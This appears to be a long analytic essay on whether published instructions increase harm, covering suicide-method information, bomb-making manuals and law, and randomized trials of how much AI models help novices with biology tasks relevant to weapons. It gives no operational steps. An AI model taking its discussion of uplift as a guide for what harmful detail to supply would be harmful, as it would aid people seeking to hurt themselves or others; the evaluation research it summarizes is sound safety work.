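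This objection is weaker against the research on celebrity suicides. The public does not choose when a famous person dies, and unrelated causes are unlikely to coincide with such deaths repeatedly in different countries. An economic shock, for instance, would not obviously raise suicides by the celebrity's method more than suicides by other methods. Studies of individuals have also found that suicide stories can worsen mood and increase suicidal thoughts, especially among people who have contemplated suicide before. It is therefore reasonable to read the celebrity findings as causal, but a causal claim about any single film or attack is much less secure.

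### How an effect of instructions should look

If instructions cause harm by making people more able to act, that harm should follow a different pattern from the one researchers look for after a celebrity's death.

| | Effect of an example | Effect of an instruction |
|---|---|---|
| **Duration** | Strongest around the coverage, fading over weeks | Lasts while people can find the text, and may build slowly |
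| **Methods** | Several methods, with the reported one rising most | Only the method described |
| **Person portrayed** | Stronger when readers identify with that person | The same whoever appears, or if nobody does |
| **Attempts and deaths** | Both rise | Deaths may rise without more attempts |

The effects differ in duration because an example depends on attention, which moves on to other news, while instructions can still be found a year later. The last row follows from the formula for expected events, since better knowledge can raise the chance that an attempt is fatal even if no more people make one. If the only effect is that people switch methods, total deaths rise only when the method described is more often fatal than the one it replaces.

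No single row is enough to tell the effect of instructions from that of imitation. A rise in only one method could come from a widely reported death that made the method easy to recall. Instructions might also make an act look manageable and so encourage more people to try it. The rows are more informative together. Imitation would be hard to credit for a lasting rise in one method that began when a text about it appeared and did not follow a famous death.

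On two of these points, the existing evidence looks more like the effect of an example. Niederkrotenthaler and colleagues note that suicides do not rise after the death of a famous person whom audiences regard as a villain. Reports of a villain's death can give as much information about the method as reports of a hero's, so information alone cannot explain the difference. The rise in deaths by other methods also suggests the effect of an example, if the reported method's usual share is well below 43%.

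The evidence on how long the effect lasts is weaker than its reputation suggests. Mohiyeddini calls the effect on suicide short-lived, but the BMJ meta-analysis could not test this, because it excluded studies that only followed deaths for longer than two months. Within that limit, it found no clear fading. Suicides rose by 9% in studies with up to two weeks of follow-up and by 14% in those with longer follow-up, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Niederkrotenthaler and colleagues set the limit because research on imitation rarely covers longer periods, and different mechanisms may operate over them.

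They also excluded 19 reports on newly emerging methods, those that had accounted for less than 5% of suicides before the media covered them. Studies of such methods typically follow deaths for longer than usual. Excluding these reports makes sense in a study of imitation. But a description can teach readers the most when few of them have heard of the method, so the excluded reports are among the most likely to show an effect of information.

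## What happened when instructions were published

In 1991 a how-to book on suicide became a best-seller in the United States. It addressed people with terminal illnesses and recommended two methods, one much rarer than the other. Its publication is the closest thing researchers have to a natural experiment on the effects of publishing instructions, because many readers got the same advice at about the same time.

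A national study by Marzuk and colleagues (1994) in the *American Journal of Psychiatry* compared suicides in 1990 and 1991. Suicides by the rarer method rose 30.8%, from 334 to 437, and those by the more common method rose 5.4%, from 3,143 to 3,314. The number of suicides by each other method did not change, and neither did the total.

Marzuk, Tardiff and colleagues (1993) had earlier reported a similar pattern in New York City, where suicides by the rarer method rose substantially in the year after publication, but suicides by other methods and the overall suicide rate did not change significantly. The two results are not independent, because the national count includes New York.

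### Switching methods or additional deaths

The pattern looks like method substitution. If the book had led many people to die who would otherwise have lived, total suicides should have risen. After a celebrity's suicide, deaths by the same method rise by 30%, similar to the increase after the book, but total suicides also rise, by 13%. The book's apparent effect is narrower, which fits with it mainly informing people who already meant to act.

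The flat total fits a complete switch between methods, but it also fits a mixture of switching and additional deaths. Together, the two methods accounted for 274 more deaths in 1991 than in 1990. The United States had roughly 30,000 suicides a year at the time, so even if all 274 deaths had been additional, the total would have risen by less than 1%. A count that large can change by a few hundred from year to year by chance alone.

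Chance is unlikely to explain the increase in the rarer method. Its count rose by 103, and a count of that size would seldom change by more than about 55 by chance. The count for the more common method rose by 171, which is only slightly more than chance would usually produce.

Something other than the book's advice could have caused the change. The team compared only two years, so they could not tell whether the rarer method was already becoming more common. Some of the deaths in 1991 presumably came before the book had reached many readers, and nobody can tell from national counts who had read it. News coverage of the best-seller may also have brought the methods to mind for people who never opened it. The researchers concluded that their data support the idea that the book influenced people's choice of method but "cannot conclusively prove" it.

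Totals also can't show whether individuals switched from one method to another. If the book led to 100 additional deaths in a year when better care prevented 100 others, the total would be the same as if 100 people had switched methods.

### Why a switch can cost lives

Deaths rise when some people who attempt suicide switch to a more lethal method, even if the number of attempts stays the same. In the invented example below, 1,000 people attempt suicide in a year. Method A kills 60% of those who use it and method B kills 5%. A text about method A then leads 100 people to use it instead of method B.

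| | Attempts before | Deaths before | Attempts after | Deaths after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Method A** | 100 | 60 | 200 | 120 |
| **Method B** | 900 | 45 | 800 | 40 |
| **Total** | 1,000 | 105 | 1,000 | 160 |

Nobody new has attempted suicide, but 55 more people have died. In general,

*additional deaths = people who switch × (fatality of the new method − fatality of the old one)*

If 100 people moved the other way, from A to B, 55 fewer would die. If the two methods were equally fatal, switching would not change the total. The American figures may therefore mean that most people who took up the book's methods switched from methods about as lethal, or that too few people took them up for the effect to show in the total.

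Instructions can also add deaths even if nobody switches methods. If they raised the fatality rate of method A from 60% to 70% among the 100 people who were going to use it anyway, ten more would die.

Researchers know more about what happens when a suicide method becomes harder to use than about what happens when one becomes better known. *Association Between Means Restriction … and Method-Specific Suicide Rates*, a systematic review, examined 29 restrictions on access to suicide methods. Suicides by the restricted method fell by a median of 1.18 per 100,000 people, while suicides by other methods fell by a median of only 0.09. Larger falls in suicides by the restricted method were not associated with larger rises in suicides by other methods. In Sri Lanka, some people switched to another method after a restriction, but according to *Suicide in Sri Lanka 1975–2012*, the rise in suicides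 by other methods was small compared with the fall in suicides by the restricted method, and the overall rate dropped markedly. A common explanation, set out in *Controlling Access to Suicide Means*, is that suicidal crises are usually short, so a person who cannot act at once may survive the crisis.

If restricting access to a method saves lives, publicizing one might lead to more deaths. This inference is only suggestive, because the restrictions changed people's access to methods without changing what they knew.

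### When a method is new

Rare methods that suddenly become common offer a closer parallel. *Suicide epidemics* (Thomas, Chang and Gunnell, 2011) covers three such methods, two in England and Wales and one in Taiwan. The table gives the change in annual suicides per 100,000 people aged 15 and over between the first and last year of each period.

| Place and period | Sex | New method | All other methods | All suicides |
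|---|---|---|---|---|
| England and Wales, 1919–1935 | Men | +7.4 | −0.9 | +6.5 (up 29%) |
| | Women | +3.6 | +0.5 | +4.1 (up 61%) |
| England and Wales, 1975–1992 | Men | +3.7 | −0.9 | +2.8 (up 23%) |
| | Women | +0.4 | −3.9 | −3.5 (down 46%) |
| Taiwan, 1999–2006 | Men | +10.9 | +3.1 | +14.0 (up 71%) |
| | Women | +3.7 | +1.3 | +5.0 (up 52%) |

If people had only been switching methods, suicides by other methods would have fallen by as much as suicides by the new method rose. Among men in England and Wales, the fall in other methods offset about an eighth of the rise in the earlier period and a quarter in the later one. In Taiwan, suicides by other methods rose as well. Total suicides fell only among women between 1975 and 1992. We can learn little about switching from that fall, because suicides by other methods fell by nearly ten times as much as suicides by the new method rose.

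These rising totals count against the idea that people only switched methods, but each case has a complication. Taiwan's overall suicide rate had been rising since about 1992, seven years before the new method began to spread quickly, and the trend did not change when the method spread. Thomas and colleagues point out that the rise in suicides by other methods had slowed by 1997. The new method may therefore have kept the total rising when it would otherwise have levelled off. The old trend may also have continued while people switched methods, and a recession makes the two explanations harder to tell apart.

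The First World War had disturbed the suicide rate in the years before the earlier English period, so the researchers had no reliable trend to compare that period with. In the later period, they found that a long fall in suicides ended in about 1972, roughly when the new method began to spread. But much of that fall had happened because an older method was disappearing, and the fall would have ended anyway once hardly anyone could use the older method.

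Thomas and colleagues also roughly estimate that the new methods added between 205 and 312 suicides a year, depending on the period. The estimate assumes that 30% of the people who died by these methods would otherwise have lived. They took that figure from the fall in suicides after an earlier method became unavailable, and did not measure it for the new methods.

It is less clear that instructions caused these epidemics. All three methods depended on something people could obtain, and some new methods spread through news about particular deaths. Commentators blamed extensive coverage of one woman's suicide in November 1998 for the arrival of the Taiwanese method in Hong Kong, where the overall suicide rate rose from 12 per 100,000 before the coverage to 18.6 in 2003. By then the method accounted for a quarter of all suicides, or about 4.7 per 100,000, which is most of the rise of 6.6. In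 northern Sri Lanka, local reports of two schoolgirls' deaths preceded a rise in hospital cases involving another method, from none in 1980 to 103 in 1983.

Even a news story that gives no steps can make readers more able to use an unfamiliar method, because knowing that the method exists may be most of what they lacked.

Methods that are harder to use may also spread more slowly. Among men, use of the second English method grew by about 7% a year, compared with 11% for the first. Thomas and colleagues suggest that the second required more planning and technical knowledge. Use of the Taiwanese method grew by 40% a year, which might reflect modern media or differences between the two countries.

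### Searching for methods online

The internet made instructions much easier to find. *Has information on suicide methods provided via the Internet negatively impacted suicide rates?* (Paul, Mergl and Hegerl, 2017) cites research that estimated that by 2014 about 54% of the English-language sites found through suicide-related searches gave step-by-step information on highly lethal methods. The availability of such information had tripled since 2007.

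Paul and colleagues looked for an effect in Germany, where suicides by one group of related methods rose from 184 in 2007 to 537 in 2015. Men accounted for 278 of the 353 additional deaths, yet total suicides among men did not rise significantly. This is consistent with men switching from other methods, although a few hundred deaths could again be too few to detect in a much larger total. Among women, the overall suicide rate rose by about 1.7% a year.

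The team then compared yearly deaths by these methods with how often Germans searched Google for seven terms. They did this separately for eight groups defined by age and sex. Searches for a technical term connected with the main method rose and fell closely with the deaths (correlations of 0.75 to 0.93). On its own, this might suggest that people looked up the method and then used it.

The other search terms make that reading doubtful. Searches for "depression" had correlations between 0.68 and 0.99, about as high as those for the technical term, yet nobody learns a method from a page about depression. Searches for a more specific version of the method had no significant correlation in any group, and searches for "suicide methods" tended to fall as deaths rose. The study had only nine yearly figures per series, and any two series that both climb over nine years will correlate strongly whether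 or not they are connected. Paul and colleagues call the links inconsistent and draw no causal conclusion.

They also suggest that news and instructions may work in sequence. Several suicides by the main method received publicity during these years, including those of two celebrities. A vulnerable person might learn of a method from the news and look up the details only later, in a crisis. In that case, leaving the steps out of the original story would not be enough, because mentioning the method still gives readers something to search for.

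Records of individual deaths avoid some of these problems. Rodway, Tham and colleagues (2023), in *Online harms?*, examined official investigations, mostly inquests, into 544 of the 595 suicides of people aged 10 to 19 in the United Kingdom between 2014 and 2016. They found that 68 of the 544 (13%) had searched online for information about methods. Twenty-one died by a method they had searched for and 12 by a different one. For the other 35, the records did not include which method they had searched for.

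Where the records are complete, about two thirds used a method they had looked up. This does not show that the search influenced them. Ten of the 21 died by the most common method in that age group, which they almost certainly already knew about. People may also look up a method after choosing it. The study had no comparison group, and it could not include young people who searched for a method but did not die.

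Some findings hint that online information influenced the choice of method. Young people with any known suicide-related experience online, which included bullying and posting suicidal thoughts as well as searching, were less likely than the others to have used the most common method. Rodway and colleagues suggest that some of them may have learned about alternatives online. They also think the figure of 68 is too low, because in many cases nobody had examined the young person's devices or the records did not mention online activity at all. Of the 12 who had looked up one method and died by another, eight had previously harmed themselves by the method they finally used, so experience may have influenced those eight more than reading did.

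### Bomb-making manuals in criminal cases

For most violent attacks that involve explosives, the attacker has to make something that works, so instructions ought to matter more here.

Within hours of the Oklahoma City bombing in April 1995, someone had posted directions online for a similar device. Congress asked the Attorney General to find out how available such material was and whether criminals used it. The Department of Justice (1997) published the results in its *Report on the Availability of Bombmaking Information*. A cursory search of the Library of Congress turned up at least 50 publications largely devoted to bombmaking, and one website listed more than 110 texts. Some came from the underground press, but manuals for soldiers, farmers and engineers contained equally useful information.

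The evidence that suspects used the instructions is more mixed. Between 1985 and June 1996, federal investigators recovered bomb-making literature that suspects had obtained from the internet in at least 30 bombings and four attempted bombings. Many other defendants owned printed manuals. The Department treated possession as strong circumstantial evidence of use but acknowledged that in some cases nothing proved the suspect had followed the text.

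In a few cases the connection between a publication and a crime is closer. Members of a Minnesota tax-protest group learned from a mail-order pamphlet how to make a lethal substance and were discussing targets when the FBI arrested them. A suspect in Kansas told investigators that he had built his device using a magazine's account of an earlier murder. The article was written as a story about the crime and the hunt for the killer, which makes it an example, but this reader also used it as instructions.

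These cases cannot show how many bombings would have failed, or never happened, without the literature. To estimate that, researchers would need to know how many bombers managed without it and how many people owned the same manuals but built nothing. The FBI counted almost four times as many bombing incidents in the United States in 1994 as in 1984, but its survey did not compare the rise with the spread of instructions. The Department said it had "no empirical data" on what share of the increase, if any, came from the greater availability of information. It still expected instructions to keep helping people who intended to commit attacks.

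Some of the Department's own examples suggest the limits of written instructions. Two boys in Massachusetts, aged 11 and 14, followed directions from the internet and badly burned themselves. A participant in an online discussion group complained of nearly losing both arms after trying a posted recipe. For nuclear devices, the hardest case, the Department counted about 117 threats since 1970 to set one off. Around half came with sketches or descriptions taken from public sources, including thrillers, which could make a threat sound more credible. As far as the Department knew, nobody had used published information to build a device that produced a nuclear explosion.

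### The law that followed

The Senate had first approved a ban on criminal bomb-making instruction in June 1995, but negotiators from the two chambers replaced it with the study. They removed it from other bills in 1996 and 1997, and it finally became law in 1999 as section 842(p) of title 18 of the United States Code. The Congressional Research Service's *Bomb-Making Online* (2003) describes two offences, each of which carries up to 20 years in prison:

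- It is a crime to teach or demonstrate how to make or use an explosive, a destructive device or a weapon of mass destruction, or to distribute information about doing so, with the intent that someone use it for a federal crime of violence.
- It is also a crime to give such instruction or information to a particular person while knowing that this person intends to use it for a federal crime of violence.

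Liability therefore depends on what the instructor intends or knows. The law sets no threshold for how detailed or dangerous the information must be. An encyclopedia, a mining manual and an anonymous page might all describe the same step, but a person commits the offence only by passing it on with a criminal purpose or with knowledge of the recipient's plans. During the debate, senators raised the point that legitimate explosives firms have to train their staff.

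Free-speech law explains much of this design. In *Brandenburg v. Ohio* (1969), the Supreme Court held that the government may not punish someone for advocating crime unless the speech is intended to bring about imminent lawless action and is likely to do so. The Department of Justice argued that this imminence requirement should have little or no bearing on instructions given to help someone commit a crime. In its example, someone who teaches a person in October how to cheat on a tax return due in April has helped with the crime, even though it is months away.

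That argument resembles the distinction between motivation and ability. Advocacy tries to make people want to act, and listeners may change their minds before acting, but instructions can be just as useful six months later. The Department thought instructions called for a different test partly for this reason and partly because advocacy is closely connected to political speech.

Intent is hardest to prove when someone publishes for the general public. The Department thought the government could constitutionally punish a writer who published instructions to help unknown readers commit crimes, but warned that proving this purpose might be a significant problem. Prosecutors have a stronger case when the instructor addresses a definite audience. In a case that began in 2006, they charged a man named Coronado over a 2003 talk or demonstration, alleging that he taught people to make a destructive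 device and intended them to use it for a crime. The court's *Order Denying Motion to Dismiss Indictment* let the charge proceed.

### What a manual leaves out

The political scientist Michael Kenney offers the most direct challenge to the worry about manuals. In *Beyond the Internet* (2010), he uses two Greek words to distinguish kinds of knowledge. *Techne* is abstract technical knowledge, which a writer can break down into explicit steps. *Mētis* is practical knowledge, which people develop by doing the thing themselves and which varies from place to place. Kenney argues that the internet spreads *techne* well but *mētis* badly, so it is a poor substitute for training and experience.

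*Mētis* overlaps with tacit knowledge but covers more. It includes the feel for handling materials that a chemist gets at the bench, and also knowing how to rent a flat, whom to ask for supplies and how to avoid the neighbours' attention. The last three aren't hard to put into words, but a manual leaves them out because they differ between cities such as London and Madrid.

His evidence comes from five months of fieldwork in Britain and Spain, which he describes in *Organizational Learning and Islamic Militancy* (National Institute of Justice Journal, 2010). He interviewed militants and dozens of police and intelligence officials, and read court documents. The men behind the failed 2007 attacks in London and Glasgow included medical doctors, but they lacked the practical skill of the petty criminals whose 2005 attacks in London left 56 people dead. Two of the 2005 attackers had trained in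 Pakistan, and all of them knew the country they attacked. The group behind the 2004 Madrid bombings relied on contacts from drug trafficking and on a former miner who could get explosives.

An earlier report on the same research, *Organizational Learning and Islamic Militancy, Final Report* (2008), concluded that terrorists learn mostly through hands-on training from other terrorists. Kenney adds that practising may attract the police, but skipping practice makes plotters more likely to make mistakes, some of which also attract the police. Some training camps let students use their weapons only on the last day, which kept the camps secret but left the students with little skill.

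The comparison between the 2005 and 2007 plots is memorable but weak as a test, because the plots differed in design and luck as well as in the plotters' skill, and two cases are too few to separate these effects. Kenney's interviews are also about militants who could travel to a camp or knew someone who had. People without such contacts may depend much more on text. Kenney also accepts that manuals convey technique, so his argument implies only that their value is limited.

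For *Terrorist Use of the Internet by the Numbers* (2017), Gill, Corner and colleagues coded the behaviour of 223 people who had been convicted of terrorism in the United Kingdom or had died while committing it there. Those who used or planned to use a bomb were more likely than the others to have learned online, 3.34 times more likely according to VOX-Pol, the research project behind the study. People who carried out unarmed assaults were less likely to have learned online. Offenders apparently look for instructions when the act they have in mind requires them, which is evidence against the idea that online material is of little practical use.

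But offenders who looked for instructions did not necessarily succeed with them. The same study found that those who learned online were also more likely to have met other members of their network in person, so they may have learned the practical skills face to face. Gill and colleagues describe the internet as a tool that makes planning easier but that attackers do not depend on. Their data came mostly from press reports, and they counted a behaviour as absent when no report mentioned it. Reporters and courts probably pay more attention to what a bomb-maker read than to what an unarmed attacker read, which could exaggerate the difference between the two.

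### How far text can carry a reader

Kenney and his critics may disagree less than they seem to. A lack of practical skill can limit a reader's chance of success, while written instructions still make a large difference within that limit. Suppose a novice must get through all four stages of a task. Three depend on technique, and the novice has a 50% chance at each. The fourth depends on practice, and the chance there is 10%. The chance of completing the task is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.1, or about 1.3%.

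Good instructions raise the chance of success at each of the first three stages to 90% but leave the fourth unchanged. The chance of completing the task is now about 7.3%, almost six times what it was. Even perfect instructions would raise it only to 10%. In this invented case, most readers fail, as Kenney argues, but publishing a manual still multiplies the successes, as people worried about manuals fear. The maximum is much higher for a reader who already has the practical skill, such as the miner in Madrid with his explosives.

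Many suicide methods require little skill, so instructions mainly affect which method people use. For a hard act such as building a bomb, instructions make people more capable, but only as far as they can learn from text, and readers who attempt more than that may injure themselves or other people.

Kenney was writing about material that people mostly had to study alone. *The Internet*, an earlier study by the terrorism researcher Anne Stenersen, likewise found that jihadist websites were a "resource bank" for sympathisers rather than a virtual training camp. In *'Bomb-making for Beginners'*, Stenersen examined later attempts to teach people to make explosives through online courses. Many people showed interest, but few took an active part. Unlike a manual, a course can in principle provide an instructor who answers questions and helps when an attempt goes wrong.

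## What AI-generated instructions add to a person's ability

A chatbot can offer some of the help that an instructor provides but a manual does not. Researchers have begun to measure how much difference this help makes, mostly in biology, where a task can require both extensive knowledge and practised manual skill.

### How an uplift trial works

In an uplift trial, researchers randomly assign participants to use either the internet alone or the internet and an AI system. This makes the two groups similar on average in skill and diligence, so if their results differ by more than chance would produce, the AI is probably the reason.

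The comparison group has internet access because anyone planning harm has it too. Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, argues that researchers need to compare AI with the most easily accessible alternative. Suppose 2% of novices can complete a task with no help, 10% with the internet, and 12% with the internet and a chatbot. The chatbot adds two percentage points to the success rate with the internet alone, but a comparison with no help would show a sixfold increase.

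Search engines now display AI-written summaries, which researchers have to block for the comparison group, so that group uses something closer to the internet before chatbots. The trials are therefore a good guide to what AI in general has added, but not to how much one more model adds for people who already use others.

The trials also provide little evidence about motivation, because participants attempt the task at the researchers' request. In the formula for expected events, a trial measures the chance that an attempt succeeds, not whether a chatbot makes people more willing to try.

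*STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting tests of this kind, lists design choices that can change the result. Participants who are good at using AI tend to get more out of it, and participants with access to several models can check one model's answer against another's. To measure the most that AI could contribute, researchers may have to train participants and provide models without safeguards. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* avoids "uplift" as its main label, partly because the word implies an improvement that trials do not always find.

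Early trials asked participants to write plans. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares, 2026) reviews two of them. OpenAI tested GPT-4 with 100 people and found at most a mild gain, which could have been due to chance. An exercise by the research organisation RAND found no significant difference between attack plans that people made with and without AI. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025) compared seven AI developers and found that only Anthropic had reported a trial with human participants. That trial's groups had 8 to 10 people each, who spent up to two days drafting a plan. None of these studies tested whether anyone could carry out a plan.

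### Eight weeks in a laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* reports the largest public trial of hands-on work, which the research nonprofit Active Site ran in the summer of 2025. Most of the 153 novices were undergraduates, and about half came from biology-related fields. They had 39 four-hour sessions to attempt five tasks that together model parts of the work of making a virus.

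The researchers provided a fully equipped laboratory and a goal for each task, but no procedure. Participants had to pick their materials from a list that included irrelevant ones, and could try as often as they liked. Everyone received four hours of training in using AI before the researchers assigned the groups. The AI group could use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the classifiers that normally screen for dangerous requests. Assessors did not know which group a sample came from.

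Active Site gives the success rates for each task. The three core tasks have an asterisk.

| Task | Internet and AI (77 people) | Internet only (76 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Measuring out tiny volumes of liquid | 82% | 78% |
| Growing human cells* | 69% | 55% |
| Assembling pieces of DNA* | 16% | 18% |
| Producing a virus that cannot multiply by itself* | 18% | 12% |
| Measuring RNA | 10% | 7% |
| **All three core tasks** | **5.2% (4 people)** | **6.6% (5 people)** |

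The main measure, fixed in advance, was whether participants completed all three core tasks. Four people succeeded in one group and five in the other, so one or two lucky participants could have reversed the order. The result is compatible with AI cutting the success rate to a quarter, multiplying it by 2.6, or anything in between.

The trial was too small for such a hard sequence. The researchers planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. At the rates they saw, a trial of this size would detect a doubling of the odds of success only about 36% of the time.

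They therefore pooled all five tasks in a statistical model after the fact. In this model, AI multiplies the success rate on a typical task of this kind by an estimated 1.42, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62. If 10% of novices complete a task with the internet, the best guess is that 14% would complete it with AI, with a plausible range of 7% to 26%. The estimated probability that AI helps at all is about 85%.

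The AI group also got further before failing. At every monitored step except the end of the DNA task, 21 of 22 in all, more people in the AI group than in the other group succeeded. Active Site's own summary divides the work differently and counts 16 of 17. These counts are weaker evidence than they would be if the steps were independent, because anyone who reaches a late step has already passed the earlier ones, so an early lead tends to persist. But getting further may still matter to someone who has more than eight weeks to work.

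The clearest benefit was in growing cells, where the AI group succeeded about six days sooner on average. Among people who attended regularly, 80% of the AI group and 62.5% of the internet group succeeded, a difference that would seldom arise by chance.

The trial makes it unlikely that mid-2025 models tripled novices' success at tasks like these. The models may have helped a fair amount, a little or not at all. Participants did not have to obtain materials, set up a laboratory or join the tasks into one process, so the trial was easier than a real project, but it also left out steps where AI might have helped.

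Most experts had expected better results. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 people to predict the results, including biosecurity experts, virologists and "superforecasters", who have a record of accurate predictions. The median forecast was that 27% of the AI group and 12% of the internet group would complete the core tasks. Virologists, who know the work best, made the least accurate forecasts, with medians of 40% for the AI group and 30% for the internet group.

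### What people learned from videos

Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, but the internet group had no AI models to rate. The AI group ranked YouTube above any single model, though it could split its votes among several chatbots, and it used AI more often than any single internet resource. Even so, its members watched videos when they could consult the best chatbots of the time all day, and their belief that AI was helping them fell between the second week and the eighth.

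The researchers suggest that watching a video of someone working may convey sterile technique, or the look of healthy cells, better than text can. This fits Kenney's argument about what manuals leave out. Such videos are templates that change what a viewer is able to do.

The result for growing cells does not fit this explanation well. The task depends on exactly those skills, yet more than half of the internet group succeeded, far more than the researchers had expected. It was also the task on which AI seemed to help most. Text may convey more of the skill than people assume, or videos and repeated attempts may have taught participants what they needed, and AI helped with the rest. The trial cannot show which is true, because both groups could watch as many videos as they wanted.

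*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues, 2025) reports a much smaller pilot at Los Alamos National Laboratory. Ten employees with no laboratory experience attempted a three-day task with bacteria, five using the internet alone and five using OpenAI's o1 model as well. On the first attempt, three of the five with AI succeeded, compared with one of the five without it. If AI made no difference, chance would still produce a gap at least this large in its favour about one time in four. After a second attempt, four of the five with AI had succeeded. The paper reports three of five for the group without AI, but its own counts add up to two. Staff also helped anyone who got stuck, so the participants did not succeed entirely on their own.

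The most useful part of the pilot may be a failure during preparation. The team first tried a version of ChatGPT that could use sound and video, expecting beginners to prefer it, but volunteers found it distracting and went back to text. Its instructions also repeatedly included pressing a red button on machines that had none. If YouTube helps, it is probably because viewers see a competent person doing the task, which adding sound and pictures to a chatbot does not provide.

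### Unskilled hands or bad advice

In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and colleagues (2026) reexamined the AI group's chat transcripts and notebooks for the DNA task. They found that much of the Active Site participants' difficulty did not come from a lack of practical skill, a problem that better chatbots might do little to fix. Before any laboratory work, participants had to choose which pieces to combine and by what method, a step that can be worked out on a computer and requires no manual skill.

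Many of the 60 people who requested materials asked for the right pieces along with others and then used the wrong ones, but the original analysis counted 56 of the 60 as having chosen correctly. Only 12 of those 56 (21%) completed the task, which made the laboratory work seem to be the problem. By their last attempt, 27 of the 60 were using a wrong combination and another four a wrong method. Of the remaining 29, who could have succeeded, 12 (41%) completed the task.

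About half of the 60 people had therefore failed before their manual skill could matter, and the transcripts show that the models often gave incorrect advice. The 41% may overstate how well the others would have done with better advice, because people who made the right choice may have been more capable. Practical skill also remained an obstacle, since 17 of the 29 who made the right choice still failed.

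The difference matters for prediction because a better model may eliminate bad advice but not a person's lack of hand skill. Rodriguez and colleagues found that models from 2026 no longer make several of the consequential mistakes, and that older models handled poorly written questions much worse.

### Biology on a computer

Novices gain far more from AI when the whole task takes place on a screen. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) tested 57 novices on eight sets of problems relevant to biosecurity, allowing up to 13 hours for the longest. Their accuracy was about 5% with the internet alone and over 17% when they also had AI. The study came from the AI company Scale AI and the biosecurity group SecureBio.

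Accuracy rose by a factor of about 3.5. The paper describes this as 4.16 times more accurate, but 4.16 is an odds ratio. Odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, so an accuracy of 5% means odds of 0.05 ÷ 0.95, or about 0.053. Multiplying by 4.16 gives 0.219, which converts back to an accuracy of 0.219 ÷ 1.219, or 18%. This matches the reported figure, allowing for rounding.

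The two measures diverge further as starting accuracy rises. For people who already got half the answers right, an odds ratio of 4.16 would mean an accuracy of 81%, only 1.6 times as high.

The 1.42 from the laboratory trial is a ratio of success rates, so the closest comparison is with 3.5, not 4.16. Even that comparison is loose, because the tasks and participants differed, and Chan and colleagues warn against directly comparing estimates from such different kinds of study. They do conclude that AI currently helps more with digital tasks than with physical ones. Working scientists seem to have a similar experience. Hall's *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* reports on a survey that found heavy use of AI but less help in the laboratory.

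On one set of questions about troubleshooting virology experiments, novices with AI scored 28%, experts with only the internet 22%, and novices with only the internet 5%. The models often did better alone than with a novice using them, which suggests that people were not making full use of them. However, the results for six of the eight question sets come from the same ten people, who worked with AI on some tasks and without it on others.

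The exception was a long virology problem for which Zhang and colleagues gave every participant the main published paper on the subject. The AI group scored 53% and the internet group 58%, which is not a meaningful difference. Zhang and colleagues suggest that supplying the paper made the task one of reading rather than finding sources. If so, much of AI's benefit on the other problems came from finding the right material. Some participants lacked part of the instructions for this problem, so the result needs repeating.

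### Newer models

AI companies have since replaced all the models that these novices used. Four new leading models came out while the Active Site trial was running, according to Luca Righetti, a co-author of the trial, writing for the AI evaluation organisation METR. The trial cost $1.9 million and required more than a year of dedicated work from a team of four. Righetti proposes running such trials about twice a year to check whether the quicker tests that companies run on each model reliably show what people can do with it.

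The 2026 models had mixed results on those quicker tests. *BenchBench-Cloning* (2026) asks models to design complete experiments for assembling DNA. The best model, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, scored 30.6% overall and failed 14 of the 50 procedure-writing tasks even with ten attempts at each. Many of the failed answers were nearly right, with mistakes that an experienced biologist would catch in a routine check. Few failed because the model lacked basic knowledge. These results are compatible with Rodriguez and colleagues' finding, since designing a whole experiment is harder than choosing among pieces that someone else has supplied.

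OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* (November 2026) introduces 100 tasks in interpreting raw laboratory results, including the ambiguous images that real experiments produce. This skill might matter a good deal to a novice whose experiment has failed for no obvious reason, but the benchmark tests models, not the people using them.

Companies also make their own judgements before release. In June 2026, Anthropic judged that its Sonnet 5 model could give limited help to people otherwise unable to develop chemical or biological weapons. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the stronger Claude Mythos 5.1, published in September, however, concludes with some uncertainty that the model could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon.

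Part of the evidence on Mythos 5.1 comes from specialists who worked with it and rated its help from 0 to 4. A 2 means it saves an expert meaningful time and fills gaps in neighbouring fields, and a 4 means it provides rare insights like those of a world-leading expert. The biologists' median rating was 2. Two chemists found the model comparable to a knowledgeable specialist, a third gave it 0, and nobody gave it a 4. These ratings are opinions from a small panel with no comparison group, so they don't measure uplift as the trials do.

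Automation could also weaken the physical barrier. Chan and colleagues describe three experiments in which a laboratory robot assembled DNA by following scripts written by an AI model. The operator's manual skill matters less if a robot does the handling, although someone still needs access to the robot and has to notice when something goes wrong.

### Details, approaches and choices

A trial measures the combined effect of everything AI adds. To judge a particular answer, it helps to separate three services a chatbot can provide, which correspond to Bostrom's data, idea and attention hazards.

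The most obvious thing AI-generated instructions add is detail. In the Active Site trial, participants readily obtained step-by-step instructions for growing cells, but for the DNA task the models often gave them the wrong sequences and materials. Specialists who tested Mythos 5.1 also found that some of its figures were guesses. Details add little if the user could easily have found them, and wrong ones can waste weeks. Unlike a manual, a chatbot can fit the details to the user's own failed attempt. Zhang and colleagues found signs that this helps. Only 12% of novices rated error detection as the most useful kind of help, but AI appeared to make major errors in their answers considerably more likely to be corrected, though the estimate is very uncertain.

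A chatbot can also suggest an approach. Mythos 5.1 seems weak at inventing approaches, since testers found that it rarely produced new ideas and kept returning to the same design however they phrased the request. But an approach that specialists already know can be new to the user. As with Bostrom's example of fission, the suggestion most helps someone who can work out the rest, such as an expert from a neighbouring field.

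Third, a model can help a person choose among options that are already known. Testers found Mythos 5.1 very strong at selecting scenarios, and Anthropic's science fellows reported that it challenged weak ideas and helped them sort good options from bad. An uplift trial can detect this help even if every option is already public, because the internet group has to sort the options itself. The virology problem for which everyone received the key paper hints at how much sorting can help.

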